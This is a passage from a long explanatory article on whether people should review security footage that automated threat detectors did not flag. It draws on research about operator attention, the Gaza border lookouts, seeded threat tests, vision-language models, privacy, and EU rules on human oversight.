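These figures are the chances that an operator has the event in view, and they don't account for inattentional blindness. Real operators may do better because they can notice sudden movement on a neighbouring screen and don't watch in a fixed order, or worse because some of their cameras may not be on any screen.

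A person adds less to a detector when they have more cameras to watch. Suppose software flags 80% of a certain kind of visible threat. A person watching one screen who noticed 45% of the rest (the share of people who noticed the parcel) would raise the total to 89%. If the same person had 16 cameras and the threat lasted nine seconds, the total would rise to only about 82%.

Reducing the number of screens doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hodgetts and colleagues cite an experiment by Stainer and colleagues (2017) in which detection got worse as the amount of visual information increased, whether in one scene or across several. One camera on a crowded station concourse can be harder to watch than four on empty corridors. Trained operators seem to cope by choosing what to watch. In another study, they spent more time looking at a single picture they had selected than at the display of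 many scenes. This works well if they correctly predict where trouble will start.

Extra cameras help investigators even if nobody was watching at the time, because they can search the recordings afterwards for as long as they need. Guards need the picture while they can still intervene. On 19 October 2025, thieves stole eight crown jewels from the Louvre in broad daylight, which led to a year of police, government and parliamentary inquiries, according to The Straits Times' *After a year in turmoil, the Louvre faces uncertain future* (2026). The museum has since added surveillance cameras and anti-intrusion systems, according to Irish Examiner's *Louvre reopens Apollo Gallery after heist, but no jewels on display* (2026). The new cameras will help guards stop a burglary only if software raises an alert or someone has the right view on a screen during the few minutes when guards can intervene.

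### What people notice without an alert

Despite these weaknesses, people can recognize a threat that nobody has described to them in advance. For example, a guard who knows the building might flag a man who photographs the same door three days in a row, while software that detects drawn guns or abandoned bags will not.

Much of the ability to detect threats comes from knowing what is normal. Hodgetts and colleagues point out that looking around is natural in a shopping centre but odd in an airport queue, where everyone faces forward. Even in the queue, it means little unless the person is also, say, staring at the cameras or trying to hide something. Operators often say they have a "sixth sense" for trouble, and there is some evidence that this reflects a real skill. When watching ambiguous scenes, trained operators agreed more closely than untrained people about where to look.

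Judging by experience can also mislead operators. Hodgetts and colleagues report that operators often single out young men, especially those in hooded sweatshirts or baseball caps. An operator who follows a harmless teenager for five minutes is not watching the other screens. Some control rooms make this more likely by telling operators only to "do surveillance", which leaves each operator to decide what counts as suspicious.

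The review predates current AI, so some of the technical advantages it attributes to people have probably shrunk. Its example is a suspect who takes off a black sweatshirt and continues in a white T-shirt, a change that could defeat tracking software at the time. People's knowledge of what usually happens at a particular place will likely remain an advantage for longer, because so much of it comes from colleagues, earlier shifts and local events that never appear on camera.

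### Warnings from the Gaza border

The Israeli army used young women doing their military service as lookouts on the border with Gaza, where they watched screens connected to cameras that could see deep into the territory. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) describes their job as spotting departures from the daily pattern of life. On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack across the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

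In the weeks before the attack, the lookouts saw fighters from Hamas's elite force drilling almost every day. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), the lookouts reported that the fighters practised on replicas of Israeli villages, observation posts and a tank, flew drones along the fence daily, and seemed to know where the cameras were. Another lookout described people who approached the fence with maps and came closer every week. One woman, Noa Melman, had written three reports about unusual training months earlier.

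Senior intelligence officers explained the drills as a way for Hamas to maintain its fighters' skills and morale. According to Jones and Pinfold, the senior intelligence officer for the southern region dismissed such reports as alarmist. Surviving lookouts blame rank and sexism, and both may well have played a part. But officers also dismissed Hamas's attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, as unrealistic, even though it reached them through military intelligence. Both the lookouts' reports and the plan contradicted a firm belief that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor could start one.

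A recent false alarm had strengthened that belief. In late September, officers in the south feared a limited raid around the Day of Atonement, and the army sent extra infantry to the border. *Bringing Politics Back In*, an academic study of the surprise attack, reports that when no raid came, commanders concluded that Hamas was afraid of them. It also describes how Hamas fighters repeatedly approached the fence in the open so that the people monitoring them would get used to it. People who watch for unusual activity can miss a threat if an enemy gradually makes that activity routine.

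The lookouts' record before the attack is impressive, but there is no way to calculate how often their warnings were right, because nobody has published a count of the earlier ones that came to nothing. Border surveillance also missed one of the attacking platoons holding its briefing the evening before, within a kilometre or two of the border, in an area the army was supposed to be watching, according to a military investigation described in Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

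Shortly before the attack, someone emailed a famous warning that "the sword is coming". *Bringing Politics Back In* attributes it to a lookout, but Hanauer and Connell attribute it to a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. If they are right, the email is evidence that analysts understood the threat, not that anyone recognized it on camera.

The military's 2025 inquiries did not settle why commanders discounted the reports. The investigation of the Nahal Oz base, where many of the lookouts worked, did not cover their earlier warnings. A later panel reviewed 25 internal investigations and praised the surveillance operators' conduct during the attack, but i24NEWS reports that it listed the handling of intelligence in previous years among the subjects nobody had examined. Most of what is known about the lookouts' treatment therefore comes from journalists' interviews with survivors.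 *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the military did find a broader failure, which was that there had been no discussion of the question "what if we're wrong?"

### Confidence in the barrier

Commanders also trusted the border barrier, which Israel had built at a cost of more than a billion dollars and equipped with sensors, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. When asked about a mass breach, the general in charge of the southern region answered, "They won't be able to pull off such an attack." According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, this confidence led military and intelligence leaders to largely stop collecting information on the intentions of Hamas's battalions and brigades, and to station fewer troops along the border. An institution can evidently come to rely on an alarm system much as a single operator can.

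The attackers crossed the barrier at its weakest part, the fence above ground. Most of the money went on the underground wall, meant to stop tunnels. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by the broadcaster N12, reports that only 122 million of about 5 billion shekels (roughly 2.4%) went on the fence. A senior officer said the fence was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes. The defence ministry replied that it was designed to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives. According to the German broadcaster DW, planners had expected an invasion from up to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

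A delay of 15 minutes can be enough if troops are ready to use it. At Nahal Oz, one soldier was guarding the whole base, and tank crews were not on standby. Better watching that morning could not have made up for this, but commanders might have sent more troops if they had believed the earlier reports.

### When the cameras go dark

Hamas used cheap drones to attack the towers that carried the cameras' signals. The army had considered an air attack unlikely, according to Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*, but its investigation found that drones disabled its observation systems. *Bringing Politics Back In* says that, as a result, soldiers in the control rooms couldn't see the breaches and didn't call for reinforcements.

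The rockets started at 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023. According to the military's timeline in Ynetnews, a lookout at Nahal Oz spotted the first group of attackers at 6:31, before they had broken through the fence, and reported them at once. Other lookouts reported an explosion at the fence at 6:33 and a new breach at 6:38. By 6:42 their commander had described the positions of both sides to all the forces in the area. The lookouts kept reporting as the attackers raced towards them, and 16 of them were among the 53 soldiers killed at the base.

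The trained lookouts found and described attackers within minutes, while they still had a video feed. The rockets had already warned everyone that something was happening, so these sightings don't show how quickly the lookouts would have spotted a silent approach. At 7:08, more than 40 attackers broke through the base's weakened defences.

A person watching raw footage is a poor backup for software if both depend on the same cameras, power supply and data link, because one attack can disable both. However, someone watching a screen will see it go blank, while a detector can fail unnoticed. Losing several neighbouring cameras at once is a good reason to send people to look, if any are available.

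## When to review footage that raised no alert

A person who watches unflagged footage will find some of the threats that software missed, but will spend nearly all of the time looking at harmless people. To decide whether a stretch of footage is worth watching, let r be the chance that it shows a threat that raised no alert, u the chance that the person notices the threat, and B the harm that noticing it would prevent. Let T be the cost of the operator's time, and A the cost of taking the operator's attention away from other work. Reviewing pays when

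r × u × B > T + A

Viewing also costs the people on camera some privacy, which belongs on the right-hand side too.

B is usually much larger for live video than for recordings, because people review recordings too late to stop most attacks. Recordings are more useful against threats that develop slowly. British police guidance, ProtectUK's *Tactic IB5* (2023), recommends regularly reviewing recorded images to identify hostile reconnaissance, in which someone studies a site before attacking it.

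### The cost of finding a missed weapon

At the invented site, about 95,000 entries a month raise no alert, and 2 of them involve a weapon. Suppose operators take 10 seconds to view each entry and notice 70% of the weapons. Reviewing every entry would take them about 264 hours a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs. They would find an average of 1.4 weapons a month, or one for every 188 hours of viewing.

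If an hour of the operator's time costs $40, the site pays about $7,500 for each weapon found. That would be very cheap if every weapon were about to be used in an attack. But if only one in a thousand were about to be used that way, the site would pay about $7.5 million for each attack it prevents. The site has no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

The 70% figure is probably too high, since more than half of the viewers in the alleyway experiment missed the woman with the parcel. It applies only to weapons that are at least partly visible. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly report 1% of harmless entries, guards would have to stop another 950 people each month, which adds 32 hours at two minutes each.

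The site could instead use the same staff time to check alerts from a lower detection threshold. Lowering the threshold so that the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% flags 1.5 more weapons a month and produces 15,000 more false alerts. Checking those alerts for two minutes each takes 500 hours, or 333 hours per extra weapon flagged. Watching all the footage takes about as much staff time per weapon if operators notice only 40% of the weapons the detector missed.

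Both take a lot of time because they spread the effort over everyone who comes in. Suppose the site can identify a riskier 5% of unflagged entries that contains half the missed weapons. Reviewing those entries takes about 13 hours a month and finds 0.7 weapons, or about 19 hours per weapon. Reviewing the other 95% would take another 251 hours and find another 0.7 weapons, or 358 hours per weapon.

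The detector's scores could supply such a group. If the scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged entries contain about 42% of the missed weapons, and finding one takes about 23 hours. This amounts to a second, lower threshold that triggers a ten-second look instead of a search. It works only if the vendor records the scores and lets the site use them, so a site should settle this before buying.

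### When people and software miss the same threats

These figures assume that people find 70% of the weapons the detector missed, the same share they find of weapons in general. But threats that are hard for software to detect may be hard for people too. Screeners missed most of the bombs inside laptops, for example, when no alarm marked them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two readers make the same mistake. They apply it to pairs of language models, but it works for any two readers who answer yes or no. If the detector misses a share a of threats and people miss a share b, the share that both miss is

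a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero when the errors are unrelated and rises as the two tend to fail on the same cases. At the invented site, a is 0.2 and b is 0.3:

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of the detector's misses that people find | Weapons found per month | Hours per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1.4 | 188 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.85 | 310 |
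| 0.5 | 24% | 0.48 | 546 |
| 0.76 (the maximum) | 0% | 0 | – |

The operators in the first and last rows both find 70% of all weapons. In the last row, though, the 30% that the operator misses include every weapon the detector missed, so the operator finds no additional weapons in the 264 hours of review.

Whether a person will also miss what the detector missed probably depends on why the detector failed. If a gun takes up only a few pixels because the camera is too far away, a person looking at the same picture will struggle too. But if the camera doesn't have the detection software, the lack of software doesn't affect what a person can see in the footage. At Antioch High School, three quarters of the cameras had no gun detection, according to the company that supplied it. A reviewer with limited time would have done better to start with those cameras.

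### Continuous, random and triggered viewing

Only continuous live viewing lets guards act on a threat that no sensor detects and that is visible for just a minute or two. It is also the most expensive option. Watching one screen around the clock takes about 730 staff hours a month, and ProtectUK advises operators to take a break after 20 minutes of watching, so the site needs a second person to take turns. Live viewing makes sense mainly for a few important cameras over a short period, such as those at the entrance to a hall while a threatened speaker is inside.

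Random samples take little time to review, but they rarely catch rare threats. At the hypothetical site, reviewing a random 5% of unflagged entries takes 13 hours a month, and the sample contains a missed weapon about once every ten months. The sample is also too small to measure the miss rate, because collecting even 20 missed weapons would take nearly 17 years.

Random sample checks work much better for common events than for rare ones. During the Olympics, the software at the Paris transport operator RATP correctly flagged about 1,200 people in closed areas. If it missed one in five such people, a random 5% of the footage would have contained about 15 of the missed events, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. The French evaluation committee was therefore right to ask for sample checks, even though they would be nearly useless for guns.

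A brief look at a random clip is also good for finding broken equipment, since a camera that points at a wall will show the wall in every clip. Watching ten seconds of footage from each of 100 cameras every day takes about 17 minutes a day.

For rare threats, it's better to wait for something that raises r. The time needed to find one weapon is 10 seconds divided by r × u. With u fixed at 70%, the invented site gets these results:

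| Entries the operator reviews | Chance that an entry involves a weapon | Viewing time per weapon found |
|---|---|---|
| All unflagged entries, or a random sample | 1 in 47,500 | 188 hours |
| Entries through a door whose detector has failed | 1 in 10,000 | 40 hours |
| The riskier 5% | 1 in 4,750 | 19 hours |
| Entries that a second, equally good detector flagged and the first did not | 1 in 2,970 | 12 hours |
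| Unflagged entries after a tip that makes a weapon 100 times more likely | 1 in 475 | 2 hours |

The row on conflicting sensors assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors. The factor of 100 for the tip is invented, and a vague or malicious tip could provide almost no evidence.

On the night of the Y-12 break-in, a broken camera and several alarms along the same fence were good reasons to look more closely. But guards had no list of broken equipment, so they couldn't plan extra viewing to compensate for the faults. A written list of conditions that trigger extra review would help, because an operator who has handled hundreds of false alerts is poorly placed to judge in the moment whether another one deserves more effort.

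The list of triggers for review should include unusual conditions that weaken the sensors or change who is around, such as heavy rain, a power cut or an evacuation. ProtectUK advises sites to have a policy on active monitoring and on reviewing out-of-hours footage when the threat level rises or after an incident. Reviewing some footage at random is also worthwhile, partly because an attacker who learns the triggers can try to avoid setting them off.

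For recorded footage, the site can reduce A by giving the review to someone who isn't also answering alerts. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), in *Optimising CCTV footage review*, recommend that reviewers work alone in a room, away from interruptions. They also warn that people are bad at noticing when two clips show different people, and often overestimate their ability to do it. This matters when a tip leads an operator to follow a suspect from camera to camera.

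### Measuring misses with staged threats

A site that would need 17 years to see enough real weapons can run a seeded test instead, in which staff insert a known threat into normal work and record whether anyone finds it. Airports do this constantly with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software projects a threat onto 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projected threat.

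Researchers compared 728 screeners' scores on 1.2 million projected threats, shown over four years at a European airport, with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in these tests. The scores measure a relevant skill, since the odds of finding the real item were nearly 1.5 times as high when a screener's hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher.

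Results on projected threats also overstate screeners' ability, since screeners did better on them than in the covert tests. Some projected images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. An airport shouldn't expect a screener who finds 90% of the projected weapons to find 90% of real ones.

Scoring one screener reliably takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. With threats in 2.9% of images, a screener has to view about 3,400 bags to see that many. A manager deciding whether to send one person for retraining needs a reliability of at least 0.8. Doubling the number of tests raises it to about 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many.

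Easy tests make individual hit rates less reliable, because when almost everyone passes, the few misses are mostly bad luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. Among 333 cabin baggage screeners, nearly all of whom scored very high, the correlation was only 0.33 even after seven months. Among 74 hold baggage screeners, who had harder images, it was 0.70 after one month.

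Threat image projection tests only the screener. The software adds a picture of a weapon to an image the scanner has already made, so the result doesn't show whether the scanner or its detection software would have flagged a real weapon. Under alert-only monitoring, nobody would look at the image unless something else in the bag had raised an alert. To test everything from the sensor to the response, somebody has to carry a real or dummy item past the detector.

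Such tests are slower, but even a modest number is informative. If a system misses a share M of threats, its chance of catching all n staged ones is (1 − M)^n. This falls to 5% when M is about 3/n. So if a site runs n tests without a miss, it can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n:

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 52 (one a week for a year) | 6% |
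| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For very small numbers of tests, the rule gives a limit that is slightly too high. The exact limit for ten tests is 26%. Ten successes are still weak evidence, because the invented detector, which misses one weapon in five, would pass all ten tests about 11% of the time.

The rule holds only for threats like the ones tested. If a guard carries the same pistol through the same door at noon 300 times, staff learn very little about how well the system detects knives, or weapons at side doors or during the night shift. Testers should vary the items, where people carry them, the doors and the hours, and should include cases they expect the system to miss. At a school, they also need to tell the police dispatcher before testing, because an alert can bring armed officers, as it did at Kenwood when the system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun.

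Projecting threats into live video is harder than adding them to an X-ray image. In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) proposed a system for British control rooms that would superimpose a threat on a live camera feed at random moments and require the operator to respond. They proposed it because earlier tests had used filmed video and participants who knew they were being tested and so were probably concentrating harder than usual.

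*CCTV*, a later experiment in Security Journal, tested a version of the idea on 73 people who watched a 90-minute recording from an industrial plant. One group saw no inserted objects, another saw generic ones, and a third saw objects related to the events they were supposed to detect. The objects seemed to make people more alert, but the benefit was not statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so inserted objects may still help. For now, staged events in front of real cameras are a better test, because they involve real movement and lighting and test the software too.

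### Whether tests improve detection

Seeded tests might improve performance as well as measure it. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so adding fake ones could make them expect threats more often and find more of the real ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students looking for a letter T among similar shapes. In the normal condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed people where it was after they answered. With the extra displays, people found more of the Ts in the original 250, with almost no change in false alarms. Grouping the extra displays into one block midway through, with a T in half of them, worked about equally well.

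The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained one of the letters, detection of the other didn't improve. In a version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people didn't look at more items before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain why the benefit didn't extend to the other letter.

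An airport that projects mostly images of guns may therefore make its screeners better at finding guns but not other threats. The test images should cover the range of threats the site's staff worry about, including some unusual ones. Even then, tests can't prepare people for a threat that nobody has thought of.

The extra displays also added targets at a much higher rate than a checkpoint would. They raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas threat image projection adds threats to a few percent of bags. At the invented site, raising the share of unflagged entries with a weapon to even 3% would take about 2,900 staged entries a month.

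Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. They compared two screening methods that took the same amount of work. In the first, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the second, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets were realistic tumours, the extra images led people to find more of them but also to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people got better at telling tumours from harmless tissue. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

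The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Howe compared the extra images with having a second person search, which is a harder standard than no help. They also had only 14 initial observers per experiment. Becker and colleagues had so few false alarms that a change of threshold would be hard to notice. If false alarms started at 1%, the threshold shift needed to raise detection from 68% to 76% would raise them only to about 1.8%. The eye movements are better evidence that people searched differently.

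A lower threshold may itself benefit a security site, because people who rarely see a threat tend to set their threshold too high. The site would need to plan for more false alarms.

### Searching before the software's marks appear

When people examine every image with the help of software, the site can choose when to show them the software's marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared three arrangements with students who searched breast X-rays, 10% of which contained a cancer. As in the 2017 mammogram experiments, the software drew a red box around 60% of the cancers. For the rest, it drew the box in the wrong place or drew none.

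In one experiment, people either saw the boxes from the start or answered once without them and again with them. Answering first reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. Most of the gain came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When there was no box on a cancer, the order made no significant difference, so answering first is not a remedy for targets that raise no alert.

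But people missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when they answered before seeing the boxes, compared with 6% when the boxes were there from the start. Kunar suggests that people who have already decided an image is harmless may dismiss a box that contradicts them. Searching every flagged bag by hand, whatever the screener decided, would avoid this problem.

In the other experiment, people could choose whether to see the boxes after answering. They did so on only 34% of images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes always appeared from the start, but had far fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that professional radiologists, too, ignored more than two thirds of a computer aid's prompts. A button that lets screeners see the software's markings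 is therefore a poor safeguard, because they may not press it when they most need to.

People who give their own answer before seeing the software's marks may search carelessly if they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tracked the eyes of 48 non-experts and found that they looked at less of the image when they expected marks afterwards. But they were not significantly worse at finding targets the software left unmarked than when they had no software, so there's little sign so far that searching less makes people miss more. Professionals who do this for years might become more careless than volunteers do in a single experiment.

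Airports could use this order by showing the plain X-ray image for a few seconds before adding the boxes. A control room shouldn't delay live alerts this way, because a guard needs to know immediately if someone is climbing the fence. It could delay the alerts on recorded clips, where a few seconds make no difference.

### AI as a second reader

Software could also do the second review. Vision-language models answer questions about images or video, so a site can ask about threats that its first detector was not built to find. They also change the decision rule by making T very small. The main remaining burden is the time people spend on the model's false alerts.

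*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on clips of either a fight or normal activity. Each model described the clip, and a separate program chose the label that best fitted the description. Accuracy was 82–86%, with false positive rates from 8.5% to 24.5%. These figures imply that the model that flagged the fewest clips caught about 75% of the fights. The best model caught about 93% but wrongly flagged a fifth of the normal clips.

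A false alarm rate of 8.5% would be far too high for the invented site. The model would add about 8,100 false alerts a month, and checking each one for two minutes would take 269 hours, slightly longer than having a person watch every entry.

But these were small models from 2025, and the technology has improved quickly. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models' descriptions of scenes were as good as the best human ones. If a newer model had a false alarm rate of 1% and found 70% of the missed weapons, it would add 950 false alerts and find 1.4 weapons. About one alert in 680 would be real, close to the first detector's one in 626. Finding each weapon would take about 23 hours of checks instead of 188 hours of viewing. If the model did find 70% of the missed weapons in practice, it would be a clear improvement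 on human review.

A vision-language model can catch missed threats only if it receives the unflagged footage. Several designs save computing power by withholding that footage. In *Cerberus* (2025), a simple filter picks out suspicious frames, and the model examines only those. The filter catches over 95% of suspicious frames, but the model never receives the rest. In *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026), a small program near the cameras similarly decides which videos to send on. Models used this way assess alarms and can reduce false ones, but a buyer who also wants to catch missed threats should ask which footage the model receives.

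The 70% also depends on the model making different mistakes from the first detector. Benschop and colleagues tested each model alone, so their results can't show whether it does. Research on other tasks gives some reason to doubt it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples of images on which three separately trained vision-language models all gave the same confident wrong answer, such as denying that an object was there. Those examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

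Buying the second model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true. In one comparison, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family. The study used text, so its numbers won't carry over to video, but how often two video models miss the same event will also depend on the accuracy of each model as well as the correlation between their errors.

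Researchers have also tested a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A model judges two opposite statements separately, and if it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. A site could similarly ask a model whether a clip shows a gun and, in a separate query, whether the clip is free of guns. Contradictory answers would reveal a mistake, but the check would miss a model that gets both questions wrong, because its answers would be consistent.

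A site can test this more directly by staging threats. Suppose it stages 100 and runs the detector and the model on the same recordings, and each misses 20. If their errors are unrelated, about 4 threats should get past both, so the model finds about 16 of the detector's 20 misses. If 12 get past both, the model finds only 8. With that much overlap, the site may gain more from a different kind of sensor or a better camera angle than from another program that analyses the same footage.

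## Privacy, staffing and legal responsibility

Reviewing unflagged footage also reduces the privacy of the people on camera. At the invented site, operators who look only at alerts view about 625 harmless entries for each weapon the detector flags. If they also reviewed everything else, they would view about 68,000 harmless entries for each extra weapon they found. Limiting the extra review to the riskier 5% brings this down to about 6,800.

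Operators who can look at anyone they like may misuse that freedom. This is a more serious worry than a few seconds on a guard's screen, which does most people no harm.

### Whom operators choose to watch

In *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong describe the 592 hours they spent observing camera operators in three British control rooms. They recorded 888 occasions when operators singled someone out. About nine in ten of the targets were male, and four in ten were teenagers. Operators watched black people between one and a half and two and a half times as often as expected from their share of the local population.

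Population share is a rough benchmark because the crowd in a city centre on a Friday night differs from the city's population. The operators' reasons for watching people are more informative. Norris and Armstrong saw no obvious reason for the surveillance in 68% of cases with a black target, compared with 35% with a white target. The figure was 65% for teenagers and 21% for people over 30. Operators watched about one in ten of the women for voyeuristic reasons. This is probably only a handful of cases because few targets were women, but the operators also knew that a researcher was in the room.

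The study is more than 25 years old, and many control rooms have stricter rules now. But Hodgetts and colleagues also report in a later review that operators often single out young men. An alert from a fence sensor gives the operator a reason to look that is unrelated to anyone's age or race. Alert-only monitoring therefore removes many opportunities for prejudiced or voyeuristic viewing, if operators can't steer the cameras freely between alerts.

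A site that reviews unflagged footage can keep some of this protection by selecting clips at random, by detector score or by a written list of triggers, instead of letting the operator choose them. It can also log who watched each clip.

### What the staff would cost

Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student, according to Matthews. At $40 an hour, the same money would pay for 14,000 hours of watching raw footage, enough to watch one screen around the clock for a year and a second for a little over half that time. Watching one screen in each of the county's 165 schools for seven hours a day, 180 days a year, would take about 208,000 hours and cost $8.3 million.

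This comparison leaves out some of the software's costs. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's three-year contract with Omnilert is worth $2.6 million, and the district also pays its own staff to review alerts. False alerts can also use up much of the expected saving, as Evolv acknowledged when it offered customers a more sensitive setting. Even so, no school district could afford to have people watch all its cameras.

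### Software that watches everyone

Alert software examines far more people than any operator could, which weakens the privacy argument for using it. In Baltimore County, the software searches images from every school camera for people and the objects around them, and the state's inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. When two operators staff a control room, most of what the cameras record goes unwatched, which protects some privacy by accident. Software removes that protection, and an update could add new functions without any visible change to the cameras.

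Software can also make more mistakes about some groups than about others. In 2019, NIST tested facial recognition programs and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. At airports, officers had to press a button for "male" or "female" before each body scan, and the software could flag a transgender passenger's body as suspicious because it didn't match the button. TSA announced in 2022 that it would replace this software with a version that doesn't need the button.

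After police handcuffed four black students at Kenwood High School over a bag of Doritos, the inspector general investigated complaints that Omnilert's software targeted students of colour. The report concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses moving objects and doesn't factor in race or gender. The family of Taki Allen, the student holding the bag, still believes race played a part. His grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called the authorities about white students.

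The inspector general's reason concerns only what the software takes as input. A program that never considers race could still raise more false alerts for dark-skinned students, for instance if it has more trouble separating a dark hand from a dark object. There is no published evidence that Omnilert's software does this, and one incident can't show whether it does. Testing for it would mean comparing false alarm rates between groups, and each rate depends on a count of the harmless students in that group who passed the cameras without an alert. An audit for bias therefore requires a sample of unflagged footage. The French evaluation committee found that counting misses requires one too.

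### How body scanners lost their images

US airports had this dispute over body scanners and settled it in favour of software. When TSA began using the scanners widely, around 2010, an officer in a separate room inspected a detailed image of each passenger's body. The officer couldn't see the passenger in person, and told a colleague at the checkpoint where to search. Critics called this a virtual strip search, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued. In July 2011 a federal appeals court allowed the scans to continue but ruled that TSA should have asked for public comment first.

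That same month, TSA announced software for its millimetre-wave machines that marks suspicious areas on a generic outline. The software protected privacy and freed the officer in the viewing room for other work. Congress required such software in a 2012 law, and TSA extended the deadline to mid-2013. Rapiscan, which made scanners that used weak X-rays, couldn't produce the software in time. TSA ended the company's contract in January 2013 and removed the last of those scanners by the end of May.

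Two years later, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The missing images may have contributed, since an officer who sees only "OK" cannot spot what the software overlooked.

The published result can't support that conclusion. It shows a high miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 99% even with only 70 tests, but the 67 misses describe the checkpoint as a whole. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the technology, the procedures and the officers had all failed in some cases, but the public figures don't show how often each was responsible or how many of the misses involved a body scanner.

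There is also no comparable test from the years when officers inspected the images. Checkpoints also did badly before body scanners were common. In 2007, USA Today reported that screeners had missed about 75% of simulated bombs in tests at Los Angeles and 60% in Chicago. Those tests may have been easier or harder than the later ones, so the rise in the miss rate to 96% is not evidence against the software.

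It is also unclear whether the officers in the viewing room caught much. They inspected image after image of harmless people, and people who rarely see a threat tend to need stronger evidence before reporting one. To find out what the change did, TSA would have to compare both arrangements on the same machines with the same items, which it may have done privately.

### Data-protection rules on live viewing and masking

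In Europe, data-protection law applies to ordinary security video whenever people in it can be identified. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits organizations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. It also requires a written risk assessment before they systematically monitor a public area on a large scale. Police work falls under a separate directive.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, compares live viewing with a "black box" system in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*. A black box system records video and deletes it after a set time, and staff open the recording only if there is an incident. The board considers that constant live viewing can be more intrusive, even though a black box keeps the images for longer. But it says the choice depends on the site's purpose. Live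 viewing is usually unsuitable for preserving evidence, but may be appropriate where staff need to intervene while something is happening.

The GDPR doesn't prohibit people from watching footage that raised no alert, but a site needs a reason for each kind of viewing, and "we might notice something" is a weak one. Reviewing a small random sample each month to measure how often the software misses events has a clear purpose and a limited scope, so it should be easier to justify than open-ended browsing.

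The board also recommends technology that masks or scrambles areas a site has no need to monitor, such as a neighbour's windows. A fixed mask reduces security very little. Some systems blur every person until an operator unlocks the image. An operator can still see a blurred figure climb a fence, but will probably miss a knife or a parcel in that person's hand. Anyone the software fails to detect stays visible. The video remains personal data as long as someone can reverse the blur.

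### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the first law to name automation bias in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and notice when it malfunctions. Under a clause reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to stay aware that they may come to trust its output too readily.

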